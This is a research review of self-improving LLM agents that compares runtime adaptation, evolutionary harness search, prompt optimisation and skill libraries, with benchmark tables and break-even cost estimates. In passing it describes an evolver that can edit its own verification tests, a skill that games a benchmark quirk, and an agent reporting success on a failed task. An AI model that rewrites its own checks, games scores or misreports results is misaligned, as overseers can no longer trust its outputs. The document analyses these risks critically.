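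There is good evidence that training improves reasoning, but the improvement depends on the reward. On one competition set, a model's single answers after TTRL were on average over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training, so it had learned to do more than copy its original votes. Results from He et al. suggest that rewards based on votes mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Rewards from outside the model can extend those abilities, as the new bound on Erdős' problem shows.

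### What weights make difficult

Training requires access to the weights, so all the training experiments described here used open-weight models. Live-SWE-agent changed only text and code, so it could also run on closed models such as Claude. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by dividing the work between models so that only the small one needs training.

Updating a model's weights also takes much more computing power than editing a file. Zuo and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs. Running TTT-Discover on one problem cost $500, whereas Live-SWE-agent has a limit of $3 per bug.

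A trained habit is harder to inspect than a written rule. Anyone can read LifeSkill's rule about strict inequalities and see whether it is too broad or wrong. Some of the early skills were misleading. Once training has moved a rule into the weights, people can discover it only by testing the model's behaviour. The training figures may not reveal a problem either, because in a collapsing run the model's reward for agreeing with itself keeps rising while its accuracy falls.

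It is hard to undo one lesson trained into a model's weights without losing the others. Removing LifeSkill's adapter, for example, would discard the rule about inequalities along with everything else the agent had learned.

Finally, new training can damage old abilities. After LifeSkill finished all its database tasks, Mao and colleagues retested it on the earlier ones and measured forgetting of 10.4 points. Simple fine-tuning on successful attempts lost 15.6 points, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, lost only 4.2. LifeSkill still had the highest accuracy on the old tasks, at 71% against DAPO's 60%, because it had learned more initially. Chen, Xu and colleagues cite forgetting as one reason to edit the prompt instead, which leaves the weights unchanged.

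Training a model on a narrow task can make it worse at related tasks, but this does not always happen. When Wei and colleagues trained their model only to plant bugs, it became worse at repairing them. But models that Zuo and colleagues trained on one mathematics benchmark also improved on the others. The results may differ because the mathematics benchmarks reward much the same habits. None of these experiments tested whether the models had become worse at unrelated tasks such as translation or writing.

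## Comparing results and costs

Evolutionary search is expensive upfront, while runtime adaptation usually adds a small cost to each task. Xia and colleagues argue that runtime adaptation is cheaper and better, because Live-SWE-agent outscored three evolved agents without any search.

### The 60-task comparison

The evidence comes from the 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, on which Live-SWE-agent was compared with three systems that edit their own code: the Darwin and Huxley machines and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA).

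| Agent | Tasks solved | Score | Offline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 30 | 50.0% | Stuck in a loop |
| Darwin machine | 32 | 53.3% | 1,231 hours |
| Huxley machine | 34 | 56.7% | 512 hours |
| Live-SWE-agent | 39 | 65.0% | 0 |

All four agents ran on GPT-5 mini, so the backbone doesn't explain the gap. But Xia and colleagues took the other three systems' results from *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which reports running all three searches with GPT-5 writing the edits and GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks. The hours are processor time allocated for 800 tests, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine* gives 517 for its own system, not 512. SICA's search ran into repeated errors after 360 tests because its prompts had outgrown the model's context window, so its score reflects less than half a search.

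Most of Live-SWE-agent's lead probably came from its stronger starting agent. The three searches started with the Darwin machine's two-tool agent, which solved 24 of the 60 sampled tasks (40%). Zhang and colleagues had kept that agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see. Live-SWE-agent started with mini-SWE-agent, which solves 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini. At that rate, mini-SWE-agent would solve 36 of the 60 tasks, two more than the best evolved agent and three fewer than Live-SWE-agent.

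A row for the unmodified mini-SWE-agent would have settled the matter, but the table doesn't include one. Running that agent would have cost about $2.40, at 4 cents per task. The SWE-bench team says anyone can reproduce its GPT-5 mini results with mini-SWE-agent for $18.

The searches rank above tool-making when compared by improvement instead of final score. They added between 10 and 16.7 points to their starting agents, while tool-making added 3.2 points to mini-SWE-agent on the full benchmark. This comparison in turn favors the searches, because they started from weaker harnesses, which have more obvious faults to fix.

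The lead over the Huxley machine is also only five tasks, which could easily be due to chance. However, the searches tested their agents on the same 60 tasks used for final scoring, which probably inflated the evolved agents' results.

The full benchmark allows a somewhat better comparison, again with GPT-5 mini. A longer Huxley search, with 8,000 tests, raised its starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Live-SWE-agent scored 63.0%. The 1.6-point gap is about half the standard error of the difference, so the two are effectively tied. The Huxley search again used the tasks it was scored on, but much of its improvement seems to be real. On 207 tasks that are in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, but not in Verified, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and its starting agent 34.8%.

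Scores from different papers can also give the opposite ranking. Liu and colleagues' Mendel machine reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, above Live-SWE-agent's 65.0%. But it ran on Qwen3.6, and its starting agent scored 68.3% before any evolution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley and Mendel results together and notes that the models behind such scores differ. Scores on these 60 tasks therefore don't show whether adapting at runtime works better than evolving beforehand.

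### When a search pays for itself

The costs are easier to compare. Xia and colleagues put a single run of the Darwin machine at about $22,000. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent costs $0.68 per issue and mini-SWE-agent $0.56, so adapting at runtime adds 12 cents. If an evolved harness cost no more to run than mini-SWE-agent and worked as well as Live-SWE-agent, the search would pay for itself after

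22,000 / 0.12 ≈ 183,000 issues.

A team that gave its agent 100 issues a day would need five years to get there. The answer also depends heavily on the backbone:

| Backbone | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Issues to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.04 | $0.05 | 2.2 million |
| GPT-5 | $0.28 | $0.27 | Never |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | $0.56 | $0.68 | 183,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.46 | $0.48 | 1.1 million |

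With GPT-5, the tools saved slightly more than they cost, so a search has nothing to recover. The figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini are very rough because rounding to the nearest cent could change them severalfold.

The biggest omission is the success rate. Suppose a solved issue is worth v dollars, the evolved harness solves a share g more of the issues than the runtime agent, and runtime adaptation costs d dollars extra per issue. Over N issues, a search that costs F pays for itself if

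N(gv + d) > F.

With v = $20 and d = $0.12, an evolved harness that is one percentage point better breaks even after about 69,000 issues, and one that is five points better breaks even after about 20,000. A harness that is one point worse never breaks even, because each issue loses 20 cents in value and saves only 12 cents in running cost. Once a solved issue is worth more than $12, one point of success rate is worth more than the difference in running cost. The experiments so far can't measure success rates to within a percentage point, so they don't show whether a search would ever pay for itself.

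The calculation also assumes that an evolved harness costs no more to run than mini-SWE-agent. The Darwin machine's best agent makes several attempts at each task, which could easily add more than 12 cents.

The comparison also leaves out several points in favour of the search. The $22,000 figure is for a two-week run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later searches are cheaper. The Mendel machine's 96 hours on eight H100s would cost about $2,300 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, which lowers the break-even point to about 19,000 issues. One harness can also serve several backbones, which would spread the cost. Live-SWE-agent's offline cost of zero excludes the work of writing its instructions and building mini-SWE-agent.

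### Rewriting prompts instead of training weights

Developers who prepare an agent in advance must choose between changing the harness and training the weights. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a method that rewrites only prompts with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They argue that reducing an attempt to a reward discards most of what could be learned from it. If a program fails to compile, for example, GRPO uses only a reward of zero, while a model that reads the error message can identify the faulty line.

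GEPA starts with a system's original prompts and keeps a pool of rewritten versions. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a version from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. A model reads the current prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, then rewrites the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, GEPA rewrites them in turn.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it if the score doesn't rise.
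4. It tests the surviving version on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score.

One of the systems answers questions that require two searches. Its original prompt for the second search named only the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first search returns the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region.

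GEPA chooses which version to rewrite by comparing scores on each validation task rather than average scores. It finds the versions with the top score on each task, then drops any version that another one dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks each has the top score on. Suppose version A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, version B solves only task 4, and version C solves tasks 1 and 2. A dominates C, so GEPA picks A 75% of the time and B 25%. B stays in the search because it solves a task that A doesn't. On four of the benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the version with the best average.

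Agrawal and colleagues ran the comparison on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. HotpotQA tests answering questions that draw on several documents, HoVer tests checking claims against sources, IFBench tests instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information. The other two benchmarks test mathematics. A rollout is one attempt at a task together with its score.

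| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | +5.9 | 3,936 |

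GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer, but that figure comes from its most favourable benchmark and counts only the rollouts used until it found its best prompt. GEPA's total rollout budget was 3.4 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, and it had learned from only 79 to 737 by the time it found its best prompts. Rollout counts also leave out the compute used by the model that rewrites the prompts and by GRPO's weight updates.

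HotpotQA and HoVer account for over 90% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO. An older prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, also beat GRPO by wide margins on both, so the systems tested on them apparently had a lot to gain from better prompts. GRPO may also have needed different settings, since it raised the HotpotQA score by only one point. GRPO trained an adapter instead of all the weights, although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result from training all the weights.

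GRPO scored higher on AIME, where the mathematics is most of the difficulty and a better description of the task may not help much. But AIME has only 30 problems, so GRPO's six-point lead amounts to fewer than two problems on average. The overall results show that prompt evolution can be the better first step when a system has poor instructions and few training tasks, but not how the two methods compare once the instructions are good.

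Both methods prepared the system on a fixed set of tasks, so we can learn little about runtime adaptation from the contest. In an early experiment closer to runtime use, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA directly on the tasks they wanted solved, which were to write efficient programs for an AMD chip. Without GEPA, GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity, even after up to ten revisions each. GEPA raised the average to 30.5%. A single GEPA prompt shared by all tasks reached 26.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a separate prompt for each program. Some of the gain came from the chip's technical manuals, because GEPA's feedback included relevant excerpts. Giving GPT-4o access to the manuals without GEPA raised the average to 16.3%.

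### The argument for evolving in deployment

*Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) argues that preparation can never be enough, so LLM systems must keep improving while in use, under the control of an autonomous agent called the evolver.

The argument starts from the fact that no training set covers every file format and interface an agent will encounter in deployment, and that these keep changing. In the paper's example, an agent that calculates response times from a cloud service's logs starts to fail when an update renames a field. But developers could fix this instead of the agent, by correcting the log reader, testing it and releasing a new version, as they do with other software. This objection is weaker when the developers can't see the failure. According to the paper, privacy rules may prevent them from collecting users' data, in which case a local fix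 could be the only practical one.

An agent could instead work out the new format each time it reads a log. The paper describes this as wasteful because the agent repeats the same work. That is true only if the problem recurs often enough. If writing and testing a permanent fix takes as much work as working out the format five times, the fix saves work only after five uses. This may be why runtime changes to the harness helped so much in the long ARC-AGI-3 games and so little on separate Terminal-Bench tasks.

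*Position* also favours changing text and code over changing weights, because people can inspect and test changes to text and code, and because fine-tuning can erase old abilities. The best objection is that changing text and code sometimes can't match the results of changing weights. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues optimised GPU code, the frozen model's best program took about 70% longer to run than the trained model's, even though both models had an archive. *Position* does allow occasional weight updates.

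The most distinctive claim is that fixed update rules eventually stop helping, so the evolver must decide for itself what to change and when. The paper's system, A-Evolve, diagnoses failures, plans an edit, makes it and verifies it before keeping it. The paper compares A-Evolve with Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from past tasks by a fixed method. Both were tested with the same computing budget on AppWorld, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The table shows the share of 50 test tasks each agent completed.

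| Backbone | No changes | Agent Workflow Memory | A-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 46% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 50% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 52% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 88% | 90% |

A-Evolve did much better than Agent Workflow Memory with Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but led by only one task with Sonnet 4.5 and two with GPT-5. Both methods learned from a training set and were then tested on separate tasks, and nothing in the environment changed the way the log format did. The experiment therefore measured training-time self-evolution and doesn't test the claim about deployment.

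Giving the evolver more autonomy can make verification less reliable. Removing verification hurt A-Evolve more than removing any other part, so the system depends on good tests. But A-Evolve also lets the evolver edit those tests. An evolver that misdiagnoses a failure could write a bad fix and a test that the fix passes. Human review would help, but the framework makes it optional.

### Does a stronger evolver help?

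The paper's final premise is the evolution-scaling hypothesis, which holds that more computing power for the evolver leads to better adaptation. Let P\*(C) be the best expected performance that any evolution strategy can achieve with a budget of at most C. The hypothesis is that

P\*(C₁) < P\*(C₂) whenever C₁ < C₂.

The best achievable performance can't fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every strategy that a smaller one does. The further claim that it always rises can't hold forever, because no agent can solve more than 100% of its tasks. The formula describes the best possible strategy, so it doesn't predict how much an actual evolver will gain from a larger budget.

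The experiments are more informative. With Haiku solving the tasks, AppWorld scores rose as the evolver went from 1 to 12 rounds of updates and as its model went from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. But *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares a corresponding author with that paper, found almost no advantage for stronger evolvers. Seven models wrote updates for three agents on three benchmarks, and the best evolver's average gain was never more than 3.1 points above the worst's. On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use written skills, the smallest evolver, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

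One task required a database query that counted only certain events. Without a new skill, an agent running on Opus omitted the filter. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either one. Once an evolver has found the missing step, a stronger model may have little to add.

The model that uses the updates mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain from any one evolver was 19.3 points when Qwen3-235B used the updates, but only 4.4 with the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 with Opus. Opus already solved most of what the skills could help with, while Qwen3-32B often failed to use them. It loaded them only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models.

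These results count against paying for the strongest available evolver, at least when its job is to write skills, prompts and memories. They don't refute the whole hypothesis, because Lin and colleagues varied the evolver's model but kept its budget fixed. More rounds of updates might still help.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To compare runtime adaptation with prior evolution, researchers would need to give both methods the same starting harness, the same models for solving tasks and writing edits, and the same total budget for the search and later tasks combined. They would also need to set the expected number of tasks, because a search that is wasteful for 500 tasks could be worthwhile for 50,000.

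The test tasks should be new to both methods. They should also arrive in the same order, because an agent that saves its tools benefits when related tasks come close together. It would help to include the unmodified harness as one control and, as a second, the same harness with the extra money spent on more attempts. Without the second control, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from changes to the agent or from additional computing power.

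Two experiments have already used parts of this design. The Huxley paper gave all three searches the same starting agent, models and number of tests. Lin and colleagues gave every pair of models the same initial harness, tasks and limits, and scored each task before the evolver could learn from it. Neither experiment compared an agent evolved beforehand with one that adapts at runtime.

The test would also need far more than 60 attempts per method. With success rates near 60%, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time would take about 4,200 independent attempts per method. Testing both methods on the same tasks would reduce that number. At Live-SWE-agent's 5 cents per task with GPT-5 mini, 4,200 attempts would cost about $210, compared with $22,000 for the search.

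## How skills are passed on

A search or a saved tool is worth the effort only if later tasks can use what the agent learned. Suppose the calendar agent finds that the library's tests fail unless the computer's clock is on UTC, and writes a script that sets the clock before running them. In Live-SWE-agent, the script would disappear at the end of the run. Another system might save it as a skill file for other agents to copy. An evolutionary search might build the step into the agent's program, and every version descended from that program would have it too. Training might make the model set the clock by default.

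| Route | Who receives the skill | Form | What can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (discarded with the run) | Only the agent that wrote it, until the task ends | Script or note | Very little, because a fault ends with the task |
| Copying | Any agent that loads the file | Text, often with scripts | Careless rewriting, a changed environment, a poor fit with the model |
| Descent | Every later version in the lineage | Instructions and code in the harness | Later edits, including those that serve other tasks |
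| Weights | Every copy of the model | Numbers throughout the network | Further training |

An agent can ignore a skill file, and a person can delete it. A descendant agent gets its parent's whole program, including its faults, and Liu and colleagues warn that a harmful self-edit can persist in later versions. A skill stored in a model's weights is in every copy of that model, but it can't be moved to a different model without more training.

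Updating a model's weights to improve a skill can also destroy that skill. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examined skills trained into small language models. Nearly all worked alone, but they interfered with each other when the model had to use two in one call. Retraining a skill to work in combination raised the combined accuracy but largely erased the skill itself.

Some skills move from a file into the model's weights. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that also had a skill library. Between training steps 100 and 160, the number of mastered skills whose files still helped the model fell from 68 to 48. Part of this fall may be statistical, since many of the high early estimates came from only a few comparisons. But a file should also become less useful as the model learns its contents.

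### A skill that crossed between lineages

With descent alone, a discovery stays in the lineage where it arose. Hybridisation in the Mendel Gödel Machine lets other lineages acquire it. Liu and colleagues trace one example through queen-attack, a JavaScript exercise about chess.

Versions 1 and 2 of the agent failed the exercise. Version 6, a descendant of version 2, was the first in its branch to solve it. It had learned to check the tests for the required function names, expected values and error messages before writing any code. Version 8 kept this habit and also succeeded. The system then gave the record of version 8's attempt to a failing lineage that began with version 3. The resulting child, version 15, solved the exercise.

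Hybridisation copies no code, so it can pass a skill between programs that have little code in common. But the editing model could pick up an irrelevant detail of the successful attempt.

One solved exercise is weak evidence that the skill was the cause. The starting agent already solved about half of the Polyglot exercises, so version 15 might have solved this one by luck. Version 16, the agent that the search finally selected, has a different ancestry, through versions 2 and 9. If the version numbers refer to the same search, as they appear to, its lineage developed its own contract checklist without the exchange between versions 8 and 15. Hybridisation had helped this lineage in version 2 by adding the instruction to read the tests.

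Liu and colleagues also mapped the evolved changes by the meaning of their descriptions. The Mendel machine's changes cluster around extracting a contract from the tests and checking the program against it, while the Huxley machine's are more scattered. The researchers take the cluster as a sign of a general skill, but hybridisation spreads ideas between lineages, so it would produce similar edits whether or not they were useful elsewhere.

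### Moving a harness to new tasks and models

Transfer tests provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues ran the agents evolved on Polyglot, without further changes, on 60 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In a separate test, they took the harnesses evolved with Qwen3.6 on SWE-bench Verified and ran them on two DeepSeek models. The table shows tasks solved out of 60.

| What was new | Starting agent | Huxley machine | Mendel machine |
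|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: SWE-bench Pro | 10 (16.7%) | 8 (13.3%) | 16 (26.7%) |
| Tasks: SWE-bench Multilingual | 25 (41.7%) | 26 (43.3%) | 33 (55.0%) |
| Model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 (50.0%) | 36 (60.0%) | 40 (66.7%) |
| Model: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 (45.0%) | 42 (70.0%) | 45 (75.0%) |

On SWE-bench Pro, chance could explain the Mendel agent's six extra tasks and could easily explain the Huxley agent's loss of two. The combined results from both benchmarks are more persuasive. The Mendel agent solved 49 of 120 tasks, the starting agent 35 and the Huxley agent 34. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the 14 tasks between the Mendel and starting agents, in either direction, about 6% of the time. SWE-bench also hides its scoring tests, so the agent could read only the tests already in each project, which makes the transfer more impressive.

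The gain of 18 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be luck, so the harness's changes were not specific to Qwen3.6. However, the harness had evolved on the same 60 tasks, so the experiment does not show whether those changes work on new projects. Code written for Sphinx, for example, would have been as useful to DeepSeek as to Qwen. The Huxley harness did nearly as well on V4-Pro, so a harness can move between models without the Mendel machine's comparisons.

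V4-Pro's low starting score left a lot of room for improvement. Liu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models without extended reasoning, which may be why V4-Pro started below the smaller V4-Flash. The evolved harness makes the model trace a failing test through the code before editing, which may have replaced some of the missing reasoning. In the SWE-Doctor experiments, plain mini-SWE-agent with V4-Pro solved 75.2% of a larger Verified sample. The settings differed, but evolution seems to have brought a weak harness up to about the level of a good simple one.

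### What rewriting removes

Developers often have a model shorten a skill file, update it or adapt it to another project without testing the result. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen et al., November 2026) measured how these changes affect skills written by experts.

In one experiment, each of six models received a skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, with instructions to find problems in the text and improve it. The model kept rewriting its own latest version, for 30 rounds in total, without seeing a task or a result. An agent running on the same model then used the skill. On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the average success rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after 30. All six agents did worse after the final rewrite, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. Few people would rewrite a skill 30 times without testing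 it, but almost half of the average drop came in the first round.

To find out what the models were removing, Guo, Chen and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs and list entries, and counted how many of the ten skills contained each item. After 30 rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. In a skill for the calendar library, "run the tests before submitting" would probably survive, even though the model would have run them anyway, while the unusual location of the date functions would probably disappear. Rewriting therefore tends to remove the most useful parts of a skill, which are those the model would not produce without it.

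Restoring the lost items showed that removing them had contributed to the decline. The table gives average success rates in percent. LogicBench tests logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations.

| Skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| With lost items that the model sometimes wrote itself | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
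| With lost items that the model never wrote itself | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| With all lost items | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model never wrote itself recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others. Restoring everything added little more, so the benefit didn't come simply from a longer text. On MedCalc-Bench, the models did worse with the rewritten skills than with no skill, where they averaged 81.1%.

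The rewriting instructions included a target length, which may have forced some of the cuts. Instructing the model to preserve specific details might do less harm. Feedback might also help, but it protects only the knowledge that the feedback tasks require.

SkillDiff, a method proposed by Guo, Chen and colleagues, keeps the skill's text unchanged. It tags the items that the model never writes itself and adds a note telling the agent to follow them exactly. This raised the SkillsBench success rate by 4.8 points on average, or about four tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna gained the most, at 12.6 points, and the other five models gained an average of 3.2. All six improved, so the effect is probably real. But the comparison was with an unmarked skill, and a general reminder to follow the skill closely might have achieved some of the same gain.

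### When the environment changes

A skill can also become wrong while its text stays the same. Xu, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Experience Rot* (2026) with small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". The agent can see the new name in the tool's definition but writes "attendees" again for the next meeting. The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, and the agent reports success although the stored meeting has no participants.

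Some of the changes altered the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the number, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, mostly by guessing the usual convention. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with an earlier version lowered it to 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, depending on the change, because at most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting.

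These figures come from agents that had the earlier task in their conversation, but Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills. The services were unusual in accepting every outdated request without an error, although some real services do ignore unknown fields. Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent check the stored result worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

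Larger changes have caused losses of over 10 points in web tasks. In *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026), cited by Xu and colleagues, agents with stored workflows lost 11 to 14 points when a website's interface changed but the tasks stayed the same. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested several methods for learning web skills. Success averaged 41.0% on the original sites, 35.2% when the appearance changed and 18.7% when the changes affected how actions worked. Some of this loss may be unrelated to the skills, because the altered sites may be harder for any agent.

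*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) deals with that problem by comparing agents with and without experience after each change. Across 20 models, changes in resources did the most immediate damage, cutting the advantage of experience by 40 points. The size of the first drop did not indicate how much of the loss would remain several tasks later.

Testing a skill when an agent saves it cannot catch later changes that make the skill outdated. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that ASPIRE, a robot system with a skill library, checks each skill only once, on admission, and that the Minecraft agent Voyager never removes skills. It also reports the results of *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which gave agents the official patches for new software releases and asked them to update outdated skills. The best of six agents scored 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken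 updates.

Agents can do better when they can run the faulty skill. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied programs that agents had written for tasks such as the video game Seaquest. After changes to the game, the programs kept on average only 5% of their original performance. An agent then repaired them without any information about the change, which raised the average to 81%. Detecting the failures was harder than repairing them. The programs' own checks had caught only 30 of 107 failures, although a general monitor caught 104.

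In AppWorld, repairing a program for one change did not improve its performance under other changes. Some repairs also made programs worse in the original environment. Performance there fell by more than half in 1 of 58 sessions with the coding agent Codex and in 40 of 181 sessions with three open models. An agent that may return to the old environment should therefore keep the old version of the program.

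### Skills that suit one model but not another

In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) store skills as text instead of updating the model's weights, partly because a skill file can move between models more easily than trained behavior. Their agent teaches itself to use the traffic simulator SUMO. One part proposes tasks, another attempts them, and a third checks the results before the system saves anything. In about 80 hours, SimSkill collected 150 skills and 153 pages of knowledge.

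They then tested this material on two sets of 40 new tasks with three different models. The largest gain was 25 percentage points, or ten tasks out of 40, but not every model improved, and the material did not consistently reduce costs. Evidently, a model can read a skill without benefiting from it, perhaps because it already knows the procedure or fails to apply it.

The wording of a skill can matter as well as its content. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same principles at three levels of detail for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Qwen3-4B did best with moderate detail, while the 14B and 32B models did best with the most. Qwen3-8B did best with no skills. Its attempts were usually short and direct without them, and the skills led it to explore and deliberate too much.

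The MASA method rewrites a skill library to suit a particular model. A stronger model proposes new wording based on failed attempts and a profile of the target model's strengths and weaknesses. The system tests each version in the environment and searches for the one with the best results.

| Model | No skills | Shared library | Library rewritten for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 31.4% |
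| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The percentages fit a test of 140 tasks, so Qwen3-8B solved ten fewer tasks with the shared library. Chance could explain a loss of that size, but not the gains from rewriting. Those gains may not all come from a better fit with the model, though. MASA uses hundreds to thousands of practice runs, and this much feedback could have improved the library for any model. Giving each model the libraries written for the others would help separate the two effects.

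*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which a skill optimised for Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a question-answering benchmark from 62.0 to 13.6. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the skill by filling the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. The stronger model could probably still answer many of the questions, but it no longer gave its answers in the form the benchmark required.

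Other skills transfer well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) developed skills for judging the quality of answers and found that skills made with one model helped other models about as much. A skill may transfer best when it supplies facts or standards that any model needs, and worst when it corrects the habits of one model. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

### Repairing one step and testing the result

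Rewriting a whole skill after a failure risks losing the parts that worked. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAdaptor*, instead look for the step where the attempt went wrong and change only the skill responsible. The model itself stays frozen, and the repair has four stages:

1. The model reads the failed trajectory and identifies the earliest mistake whose correction should improve the outcome.
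2. It estimates how far each skill in use was responsible for that mistake. If a skill misled the agent, the system will revise it. If no skill covered the situation, the system will add one.
3. The model writes the revision or the new skill. The system discards new skills that nearly duplicate existing ones.
4. The system reruns tasks with the old and new collections and keeps the change only if the score is no lower.

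In symbols, let K be the current collection, K⁺ the proposed one and M the score on a task q. The acceptance test is

Δ = E[M(q; K⁺)] − E[M(q; K)] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over tasks.

In one example, an agent had to summarise data from spreadsheets. The system traced the agent's failure to the sixth step and then to the fourth line of a skill, which allowed the agent to finish after a superficial check. The revised line made the agent recompute the figures before finishing.

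Yu, Xie and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with the model Kimi-K2.5:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 24.6% |
| Initial skills, never repaired | 25.3% |
| Repairs without the acceptance test | 26.3% |
| Repairs without finding the faulty step and skill | 28.6% |
| Full method | 33.0% |

The acceptance test contributed more than the search for the faulty step. Without the acceptance test, most of the benefit disappeared and the results varied more between runs. WebShop gives the clearest evidence because its 200 test tasks were separate from the training tasks. On the other two benchmarks, which cover office and coding work, the gains over earlier methods were less than two points.

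Some bad edits still pass the test. If random variation gives the measured difference a standard deviation of three points, an edit that lowers the true score by one point will pass about 37% of the time. Such mistakes can offset much of a library's gains. *Synapse* (2026) cites a study of three skill libraries in which new failures cancelled out 59% of the improvements.

Comparing a repaired skill only with its faulty predecessor can also hide that neither is needed. In *After the Fix* (2026), an agent solved 22 tasks without any saved experience, failed them with the faulty skill and solved them again with the repaired one. Each time, the repair only undid the harm from the original skill, even though it looks like a success. *EvoGuard* (2026), a system that revises a skill after every task, avoids being tied to a bad skill by keeping an empty one among the versions it can build on.

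Even a large improvement in score can be misleading. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, one set of mathematics questions had an answer option that was correct whenever it appeared, and an evolved skill included a rule for choosing that option. With Qwen3.5-9B, the skill raised accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions that had the option and lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, so the skill would have been accepted on its average score even though it made the model worse at mathematics.

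## Whether agents keep what they learned earlier

Training a model on new tasks can damage its older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that changes only its harness leaves the model's weights frozen, so the model itself loses nothing. The agent can still lose a skill by rewriting the instruction or code in the harness that produced it. Anyone who saved the original harness can restore the original agent.

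### Four streams of changing tasks

Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research institute Mila measured how much agents lose in this way. They gave agents long streams of tasks in blocks of 50, with one type of task per block. Each agent kept a single harness for the whole stream, and nobody told it when the task type changed.

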